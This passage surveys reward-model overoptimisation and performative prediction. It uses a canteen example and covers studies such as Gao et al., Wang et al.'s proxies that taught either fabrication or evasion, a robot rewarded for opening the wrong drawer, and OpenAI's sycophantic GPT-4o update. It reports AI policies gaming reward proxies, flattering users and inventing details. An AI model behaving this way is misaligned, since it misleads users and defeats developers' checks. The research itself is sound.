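An optimiser that can edit the menu will mark every dish, because the mark raises any dish's score. The model then forecasts that 71% of diners will buy every Friday. If diners notice that every dish is marked, they learn that a marked dish is now as likely to be poor as good, and only 50% buy it. That was the canteen's average before the change, so the kitchen has gained no sales, and diners have lost a way of avoiding poor dishes.

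But diners may never notice, perhaps because most are visitors who eat there only once. Then 71% keep buying, and the forecast is correct. The model gives every marked dish the same score, however it tastes, so a kitchen that also wants to save money will switch to the cheapest recipes. Even if those are all poor, 71% of diners still buy.

| What the kitchen does | Forecast share buying | Actual share buying | Good dishes among dinners sold |
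|---|---|---|---|
| Marks dishes as before | 50% on average | 50% on average | 63% |
| Marks everything, and diners learn | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Marks everything, and diners keep trusting the mark | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Also switches to the cheapest recipes | 71% | 71% | 0% |

The model's predictions fail only if the diners learn to distrust the mark. If they keep trusting it, the model still predicts their choices perfectly while their dinners get worse. That result is objectionable only if it is judged by informed choice or welfare rather than by what the diners actually choose.

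More sales records from before the change would not have helped the analyst predict which of these would happen, because as long as the mark tracks quality, diners who would notice a change buy marked dishes exactly as often as diners who wouldn't.

Something similar could happen with confident wording in machine-written text. If the confident answers in the training comparisons were usually better, labelers who favoured confidence usually picked the better answer. But a policy trained on the resulting reward model can learn to sound confident in every answer.

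### Forecasts that come true

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true when people react to it.

Suppose the canteen displays a forecast of the share of diners who will buy tonight's dish, and the actual share depends on the forecast. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must equal the share it produces.

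Such a forecast may still not be worth publishing. Suppose diners copy the crowd so closely that displaying a forecast of 10% leads 10% of them to buy a dish, and displaying 90% leads 90% to buy it. Every forecast then comes true, and these two are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 0.09 per diner. A canteen that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, even if the dish is poor and the higher forecast causes nine times as many people to eat it.

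Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They let the data depend on the model in use, and distinguish two things that a good model might be:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data that arise under it any better.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that would arise under that other model.

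In one of their examples, an event's probability depends partly on the forecast. To use illustrative numbers, the event would happen on 70% of warm days and 30% of cold days if nobody reacted to forecasts. People's reactions raise the probability by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast is above 50%, and lower it by the same amount for each point below. The stable model forecasts 75% on warm days and 25% on cold days, which match the actual frequencies. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, but the actual frequencies are then 77% and 23%.

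The optimal model exaggerates, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because exaggerating makes the event more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering in a survey that has the same main title as the earlier paper, *Performative Prediction*. Steering reduces error by changing the data to make them easier to predict, rather than by learning to fit them as they are.

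If the loss measures forecasting error, a performatively optimal model brings about a predictable situation, which need not be a good one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the loss can instead reward a particular outcome, whether or not forecasts match it. The difference matters in medicine, where doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) observes. If the treatment works, the forecast turns out wrong.

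### Refitting after each change

An instrumentalist can reply that the analyst can refit the model whenever behaviour changes, as economic forecasters do.

Whether refitting ever settles down depends on how strongly people react. In the example with warm and cold days, an analyst who starts by forecasting 70% on warm days finds that the event happens 74% of the time. Forecasting 74% raises the frequency to 74.8%, and each further refit closes four fifths of the remaining gap to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if

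ε × β / γ < 1.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

When people react too strongly to a model's predictions, refitting it can go on for ever. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a driving app that names the fastest route may cause a jam there. If every driver follows the app, and it always names the road that was empty yesterday, it will be wrong every day. Perdomo shows that, even when reactions are abrupt, an algorithm that randomises its forecasts can always make them calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. But he also proves that a forecaster can pass very demanding tests of calibration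 and still have an error at least as large as that of every model it is compared with.

Refitting can also settle on the worst option available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that this can happen when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and we can construct an example using the canteen. Let s be how spicy the food is, from −1 for very mild to 1 for very hot, and let t be how much the current diners prefer spicy food. Their average satisfaction is t × s − s²/2. Spicy food attracts people who like it, so after a few weeks t becomes 0.75s.

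Each time the analyst refits the model, the best choice for the current diners is s = t. A canteen that starts at s = 1 therefore moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and so on towards 0. If it had kept s fixed, satisfaction would have settled at 0.75s² − 0.5s², or 0.25s². This is highest when the food is very hot or very mild, and lowest at s = 0, the value that refitting leads to.

At s = 0 the diners don't lean either way, so the data support the choice that produced them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. The canteen would have to try a different menu to find out that it would do better, or have some other way to predict who would come.

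Refitting works better when people react only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a smooth, strongly convex loss, any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one. Here L limits how fast the loss can change with the data, ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. When ε is small, an analyst who refits until the model settles ends up close to the optimum. But the loss defines that optimum, so if it measures forecasting error, the model will be close to the best forecaster and may still choose dinners that are far from the best.

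The "popular" mark shows the same limit. After the diners learn, the analyst refits the model, and it correctly forecasts that 50% will buy. The sales forecasts give the kitchen no reason to stop marking every dish. But if the kitchen marked all the good dishes and none of the poor ones, and diners came to trust the mark again, it would sell just as many dinners and 82% of them would be good. If the diners never learn, refitting changes nothing, because the forecasts are already correct.

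Lucas also objected to relying on frequent refitting. People sometimes change their behaviour at once, as when a government announces a temporary tax, so even the next short-term forecast is wrong. When they change slowly, the later losses still count. He noted that the fitted relation between inflation and unemployment had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the worse trade-off that followed.

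### Modelling the response itself

A more ambitious approach is to predict how people will react before changing anything. The buying formula for the canteen allows this if the analyst knows that diners will learn. For a new marking rule, the analyst recalculates q, the chance that a marked dish is good, and keeps the other numbers. If every dish is marked, q is 0.5, so the formula gives the correct 50% without data from the new rule.

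The kitchen can also use this structural model to find the marking rule that sells the most dinners. That rule is to mark every good dish and about a third of the poor ones, which raises sales from 50% to a little over 51%. But only 66% of the dinners sold under it are good, compared with 82% when the marks are accurate. Although the model now forecasts correctly under every marking rule, maximising its sales forecast still leads the kitchen to mislead its customers.

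In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) work out a structural correction for models that people try to game. In their setup, a statistician fits a model to old data that nobody had a reason to manipulate, then publishes the model. The people it scores can alter their recorded features at a cost, and they maximise their predicted outcome minus that cost.

Suppose the canteen buys recipes from outside cooks and pays more for those with a higher predicted rating. In the old data, each extra herb in a recipe's description was associated with a rating 2 points higher. A cook can add *a* extra herbs to the description without changing the dish, at a cost equivalent to *a*²/2 points. The net gain, 2*a* − *a*²/2, is greatest when *a* is 2, so every cook adds two herbs and every prediction is 4 points too high. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the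 old data for testing, does not detect this bias because nobody padded descriptions when those data were collected.

If the analyst knows the cost of padding, they can correct for it by subtracting 4 points from every prediction. When costs depend on the percentage by which people alter a feature, the analyst has to change the weight on that feature instead. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a method that covers both cases. For each candidate model, the analyst works out how people would respond to it, alters the old data to match, and measures how well the model fits the altered data.

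The corrected predictions are as accurate as they would be if every description were honest. But each cook still puts 2 points' worth of effort into padding, because a cook who stopped would lose 4 points. The padding no longer fools anyone, so the effort is wasted. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about prediction error puts too much weight on features that people can manipulate. A planner who also counted the effort people put into manipulation would shrink those weights and accept slightly worse forecasts.

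Corrections like this need information the analyst may not have. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that everyone's costs are known, and they cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the bias. Lucas argued that people's responses are predictable only when they and the forecaster understand the policy in a similar way. He therefore thought governments should follow announced rules, and saw no hope of forecasting the effects of arbitrary or deceptive policies. If an optimiser changed the menu every night and diners couldn't guess why, their responses would be hard to predict for the same reason.

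People's wants may change as well as their expectations. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems help shape what people come to value.

Still, an instrumentalist can use predicted responses for more than correcting sales forecasts. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, prove that when predictions affect outcomes but not the features they are based on, a single predictor can encode the best decision rule for each of many different objectives. The canteen could use one such predictor to choose a marking rule that maximises sales this year and a different rule that maximises good dinners next year. But the predictor would have to predict more than purchases, so the canteen would need a record of which dinners were good, which the till doesn't keep.

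## Experiments in optimising learned preference models

Experimenters who optimise against a reward model also need to judge whether the optimised outputs are good. Having people do this at every stage of training is expensive, so most researchers use a gold reward model, a second and usually larger model that stands in for people. They train a proxy to predict the gold model's judgments, optimise against the proxy, and treat the gold model's score as the true value.

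### The gold score rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured overoptimisation this way. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and the response with the higher score was always labelled as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimised the language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

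The gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy,

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

The base policy's average score is 0 on this scale. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, for example, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of 0.54 at n = 10, 0.71 at n = 100, 0.75 at n = 1,000, which is close to the peak, and 0.70 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it still fit the data.

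Larger proxies had a smaller β. In the illustration, halving β doubles the peak gold score to 1.5 and moves the peak from about 6 nats of divergence to 25. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion drafts per prompt to reach 25 nats, so nobody would see the gold score decline beyond that point. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy, although it also needs more divergence to achieve the same gain.

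Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit formula for the effect of data.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxy models with the same average loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, an instrumentalist could judge a model's fitness as an optimisation target from its predictive record alone. The researchers describe their results as weak evidence for this idea. The test conditions were also favourable, because the held-out pairs came from the policy the researchers later optimised, and the gold model labelled them without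 noise.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but it did not. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a higher gold score. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. They tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that the trend may break once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

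Other researchers have found the same rise and fall with different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fit a language model to preference pairs without training a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are the gold standard. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. During training on medical questions, the gold score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising and reached 72%.

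However, an imperfect proxy need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among a model's outputs, where results can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a much steeper fall, but with a proxy they wrote by hand. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. As the proxy reward rose, accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50% to 7%. The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses containing a properly formatted one fell from 90% to 11%.

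The cause may simply be that many responses hit the token limit before reaching the answer. The instructions put the answer on the last line, responses could not exceed 256 tokens, and the reward for length continued past that limit. Sahoo and Shenk did only one training run. In any case, the instrumentalist defence doesn't cover their proxy, because nobody had shown that the proxy predicts anyone's judgments.

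### Does a more accurate model give a better result?

If predicting choices well made a reward model a valid optimisation target, policies trained on more accurate reward models should perform better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* with ten reward models built on Llama 3 8B. They trained all ten on the same preference data but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

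More accurate proxies tended to achieve a larger share of the possible gain. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning with PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in results with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75. But proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results, and under PPO the most accurate proxy typically produced roughly the second-best of the nine policies.

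Wen and colleagues found that the usefulness of an accuracy test also depended on which responses it compared. The most informative tests for PPO compared responses that the gold model ranked near the top with middling ones, while comparisons between middling and poor responses were more informative for best-of-n. They suggest that PPO optimises more aggressively, so a proxy's mistakes about the best responses matter more.

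Proxy accuracy also did not predict overoptimisation. The gold score hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels. With a gold model trained on data in which 15% of labels were reversed, the gold score eventually fell under nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those that had caused no fall with the first gold model. If the only errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would have determined how much of the proxy's gain was real.

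Random label reversals are a mild test, though, because labelers who favour long or confident answers consistently err in the same direction. The ten models also shared a base model and a dataset, so they were probably more like one another than like a person.

### A perfectly accurate model that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues found a different reason why an accurate reward model can give poor results. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, learn from differences in score between the outputs a policy currently produces. Suppose the recipe generator writes two recipes equally often. Training starts to favour the better one ten times faster if their scores are 1 and 0 than if they are 0.1 and 0, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

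Reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's own outputs, measures this separation. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn outputs. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. After this rescaling, a model has low variance if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, perhaps because its scores differ widely only for outputs the policy almost never produces.

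"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time policy-gradient training needs to achieve a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reward variance is how much the reward model's scores vary across the initial policy's responses to a prompt. When it falls a thousandfold, the minimum training time grows tenfold. This bound does not depend on the reward model's accuracy.

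To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several proxy reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. Five of the proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from Pythia's own outputs rather than an existing dataset. They built one more proxy by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing any rankings.

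| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from Pythia | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from Pythia | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from Pythia | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold model | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with gaps shrunk | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with shrunken gaps between its scores raised the gold score much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on the best proxy even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score did. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at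 0.94.

The −0.51 comes from only a handful of rewards, one of which is a perfectly accurate model that the researchers designed to produce slow learning, so it does not establish that accuracy does harm. The researchers also say that the relationship can change with the choice of models. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the gold score, because it was inaccurate.

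The result also concerns how fast a policy improves, not where it ends up. A perfectly accurate model ranks the best output first, so a policy trained on it for long enough still moves towards that output. In longer training runs, gold scores under the imperfect proxies levelled off early and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

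This complicates the instrumentalist's position but doesn't refute it. A developer with a fixed training budget can't choose between reward models on accuracy alone, and the better choice may depend on the policy, since the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. But slow learning only makes the improvement smaller than people hoped for, and doesn't leave them worse off as a wrong target can.

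### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, come closest to directly testing whether models that predict preferences equally well are equally good optimisation targets. They built one proxy from a Qwen model and one from a Llama model and trained both on comparisons from the same pool, reducing the data for the stronger Qwen proxy until both had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against each proxy. They defined true value as the average score of two larger reward models.

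The title borrows from economics, where rent-seeking means gaining income without creating anything of value. Wang and colleagues measure the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score does not match:

unmatched share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

By the end of training, this share was 41% and 43% for the two Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the two Llama policies. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the gold score fell more in a run with a weaker penalty.

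The policies' behaviour changed greatly in ways the average gold score did not show. Wang and colleagues asked each policy ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about roughly 300 things that don't exist, including studies, laws and towns.

| Policy and training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
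| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and policies trained on it made up details almost every time. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it typically explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. That made them more honest about things that don't exist, but the Llama policy became useless for ordinary questions. Held-out accuracy was the same for both proxies, so it could not have revealed either tendency.

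Both proxies also scored responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion about as highly as responses that didn't, while the gold model scored the sycophantic responses much lower. Yet sycophancy did not increase during training. When a reward model merely fails to penalise a fault, training does not push the policy to commit it more often, unless the fault lets the response include something that scores well.

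Better prediction did help in this study. Under best-of-64 optimisation, the unmatched share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Occasional checks during training helped as well. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score on a random sample of outputs and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the output by too much. Without checks, AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the base policy's 67% of the time. Checking 20% of outputs raised this to 71%, but checking 2%, with penalties ten times as large, made almost no difference. Checking 20% of all training outputs would be a lot of work for human judges.

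These policies and proxies have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and AI systems did all the judging, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. The contrast between the two proxies is better supported, because it appeared with both policies.

### Successes and failures that rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a failure can grow unnoticed while the success rate improves. A developer who accepts reward gains that the true value doesn't match, as long as the true value keeps improving, might therefore miss such a failure. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from images of the attempt whether the robot followed the instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so the researchers did not need a gold model.

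Over five training runs, the robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and its rate of failure by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Robometer had looked like a good predictor largely because most failures were easy to recognise. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt by the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but in most of the failed attempts little happened. When it compared a success with an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

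Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each attempt by exp(score/λ), which explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every attempt received the average score for its kind, a penalty of λ = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. In the experiment they reached about 27% and 25%. Robometer scored successes higher than wrong-drawer attempts on average, but wrong-drawer attempts still became more common, while attempts in which the robot did almost nothing became less common.

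Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training on another task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

The drawer result also held on a real robot. In 120 attempts with each kind of policy, training on Robometer raised successes from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong drawers from 8.3% to 24.2%. Stronger optimisation can reduce success. In a variant where training only chose among 24 fixed movement patterns, one algorithm settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong drawers came to dominate, and success fell.

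Once the researchers had identified the problem, they could fix it. They used the simulator to redraw each attempt with the unmentioned drawers in their original positions, and had Robometer score the new images. Success then rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer errors rose by only 1.9. For a reward model that judges essays or advice, nobody has a comparable way to remove one known mistake and leave everything else unchanged.

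Robometer estimates whether a task succeeded and doesn't predict people's choices, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference models. But held-out comparisons of text can fail to reveal the same weakness. If most of the rejected answers are obviously bad, a reward model can score well on them without being able to tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

### An update that users liked

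In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

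OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had reacted well. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

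OpenAI's update was not a controlled experiment because it combined changes to memory, training data and the use of feedback. OpenAI offers only an early assessment of what each change contributed, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy came from optimising for user ratings.

The A/B test is more informative than the training details because people judged the optimised model directly. Users preferred the update, but OpenAI later judged that it was not good for them. Even a reward model that predicted thumbs-up ratings perfectly could have led to the same release.

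### What gold models miss, and what people find

A gold model can't reveal a gap between the labels and what people really want, because its score counts as the true value by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study, which measured the gap between a proxy and its labels. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained to predict those human judgments would have given the trick a high score too.

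Proxies may also share weaknesses with the gold model used to evaluate them. In the 2022 experiments, both used the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model had labelled all the proxy's training data. If both overrate the same bad answers, the gold score keeps rising while real quality falls. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their gold scores against AI judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with the gold model on about 86% of pairs. However, the judges and the gold model could still make the same mistakes.

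Gold models can also make preferences look easier to learn than they are. Unlike people, the 2022 gold model always gave the same label to the same comparison. A proxy trained on the same number of human comparisons would learn from noisier data and may therefore be less accurate.

In their 2020 summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees against a reward model trained on human comparisons, then had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, labelers liked them less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. The rise and fall in quality therefore also appears when people, rather than a gold model, judge the outputs.

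Human judges have also confirmed that moderate optimisation can work very well. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The improvement came from both imitating human answers and optimising a reward model, but it would be hard to explain if reward models were useless as targets.

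*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) studies how much people gain when someone optimises a proxy slightly, for example by picking the highest-scoring of several outputs. It measures the gain on held-out human ratings, and uses repeated ratings because one person's rating of one output is unreliable. Repetition averages out random disagreement between raters, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

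## Tests that could separate adequate predictors from adequate targets

Experimenters learned which reward models were good targets by optimising against them and judging the results. A developer choosing a reward model would like to find out earlier and with less work. Held-out accuracy isn't enough to tell them, because policies trained against two proxies that were both 79.8% accurate learned opposite habits.

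A better test must pass some models that guide an optimiser well, because a test that fails all models cannot help anyone choose between them. It must also fail some models that predict human choices well but guide an optimiser badly. Finally, the tester must be able to run it without knowing the true value of every option, since anyone who knew that could optimise for true value directly. The tester may still have people judge a sample of outputs.

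A highly accurate predictor can fail the second condition badly. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, recalls John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884, which were right 96.6% of the time. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

### Testing on the optimised policy's own outputs

Developers could test the reward model on outputs from the optimised policy instead of on a fixed set of comparisons. They would sample pairs of these outputs, have people pick the better one in each pair, and count how often the reward model scores that one higher.

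This test would have exposed the error in the straight-line model of Ana's taste for salt. Once the generator writes dishes with 8 to 10 grams of salt, Ana prefers the less salty dish in every pair, so the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

The same test would miss the loss of fibre. After optimisation, every recipe has as little fibre as possible, so the recipes in a pair differ only in features that the model scores correctly. The model could have perfect accuracy even if every dish is worse for Ana than what the canteen used to serve. Comparing optimised outputs with outputs from the base policy would reveal the loss, provided that the judge can tell how much fibre a dish contains, which Ana can't do at dinner.

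Sampling from the optimised policy also requires training it first. Wen and colleagues tested proxies on outputs the policy produced before optimisation, but these tests did not consistently predict results better than RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons between responses from various models.

### When a good checker gets a bad score

Fresh outputs can also make a good model look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks with two requirements, each scored by a separate checker. One task is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where an answer succeeds only if the number is right and the policy has boxed it, as the format requires.

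A developer can check whether the format checker still works by testing whether it scores successes above failures on fresh outputs from the current policy. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Some failed answers have the wrong format, while others have the right format but the wrong number. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then

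AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross.

A_own is the format checker's AUC for separating successes from badly formatted answers, which is its intended task. A_cross is its AUC for separating successes from well-formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker gives successes and well-formatted wrong answers the same score, so its A_cross is 0.5 and its overall AUC is 1 − q/2.

| GSM8K | Before training | After training |
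|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Answers that succeed | 30% | 65% |
| Failures in the right format (q) | 16% | 96% |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| AUC of the learned format checker | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| A_own of the learned format checker | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Training nearly eliminated formatting errors, so almost all the remaining failures were wrong numbers. The perfect checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.52, although the checker had not become any worse. A score that low doesn't constrain A_own, because any value from 0 to 1 is compatible with the measurement once q is at least as large as both the AUC and 1 minus the AUC.

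The audit can wrongly rank a checker that is slightly worse at its own job above a better one, if the worse checker's output also carries some information about the other requirement. This advantage grows with q. In an engine-design task, a learned checker of whether designs were feasible had an A_own of 0.966 and an A_cross of 0.519. By the formula, it scores higher than a perfect checker when q exceeds 0.64. At the actual q of 0.97, it scored 0.532 and the perfect checker scored 0.515. The ranking did not reverse on GSM8K, because the learned format checker's A_cross was below 0.5.

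A developer who sees the score fall may retrain the checker on fresh outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on a benchmark in which language models design software to process heart signals on a small device. The checker must recognise designs that stay within the device's time and memory limits, and at first it did so perfectly. They tried two language models and two kinds of checker, and the table shows the combination in which retraining raised violations most. AUC measures how well the checker separates designs within the limits from those that break them.

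| Checker | AUC on the original policy's designs | AUC on another model's designs | Limits broken after best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |
| Retrained on overall success | 0.57 | 0.49 | 20.6% |
| Retrained on whether designs fit the device | 0.77 | 0.78 | 17.7% |
| The same, plus designs from the original policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.1% |

Almost all of the original checker's 15.1% was unavoidable, because some sets of 16 contained no design within the limits. Retraining on overall success taught the checker to predict the wrong thing. Retraining on the right labels still did damage, because the trained policy seldom broke the limits and supplied few examples of failure. Adding an equal number of designs from the original policy prevented the damage in all four combinations.

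The proposed repair is to keep examples of failure and use them to test and retrain a checker. Finding new examples takes a lot of work, because at a q of 96%, a hundred random failures include only about four formatting errors. A tester with stored failures can instead build two test sets with different known values of q and solve for A_own. If the AUC is 0.9 at q = 20% and 0.6 at q = 80%, then A_own is 1 and A_cross is 0.5. This works only while the stored failures resemble the ones the checker will be used on. In one case, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on designs from a different distribution.

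The formula is exact, but the evidence of harm from retraining comes from small checkers on one benchmark, with a mechanical requirement. One of the six predictions Cieślak and Łubiński registered in advance also failed, because retraining did not reliably raise the audit score. Still, the same difficulty arises with a reward model that has taught a policy not to be rude. The policy's new outputs contain hardly any rudeness, so a tester who looks only at them can't tell whether the reward model would still penalise rudeness.

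### The highest-scoring outputs

A tester can also focus on responses that the reward model scores highly, because in best-of-n sampling with n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the policy's outputs by score. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that a reward model predicted human choices less well when it scored both responses highly. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores because averages hide disagreements among high scores.

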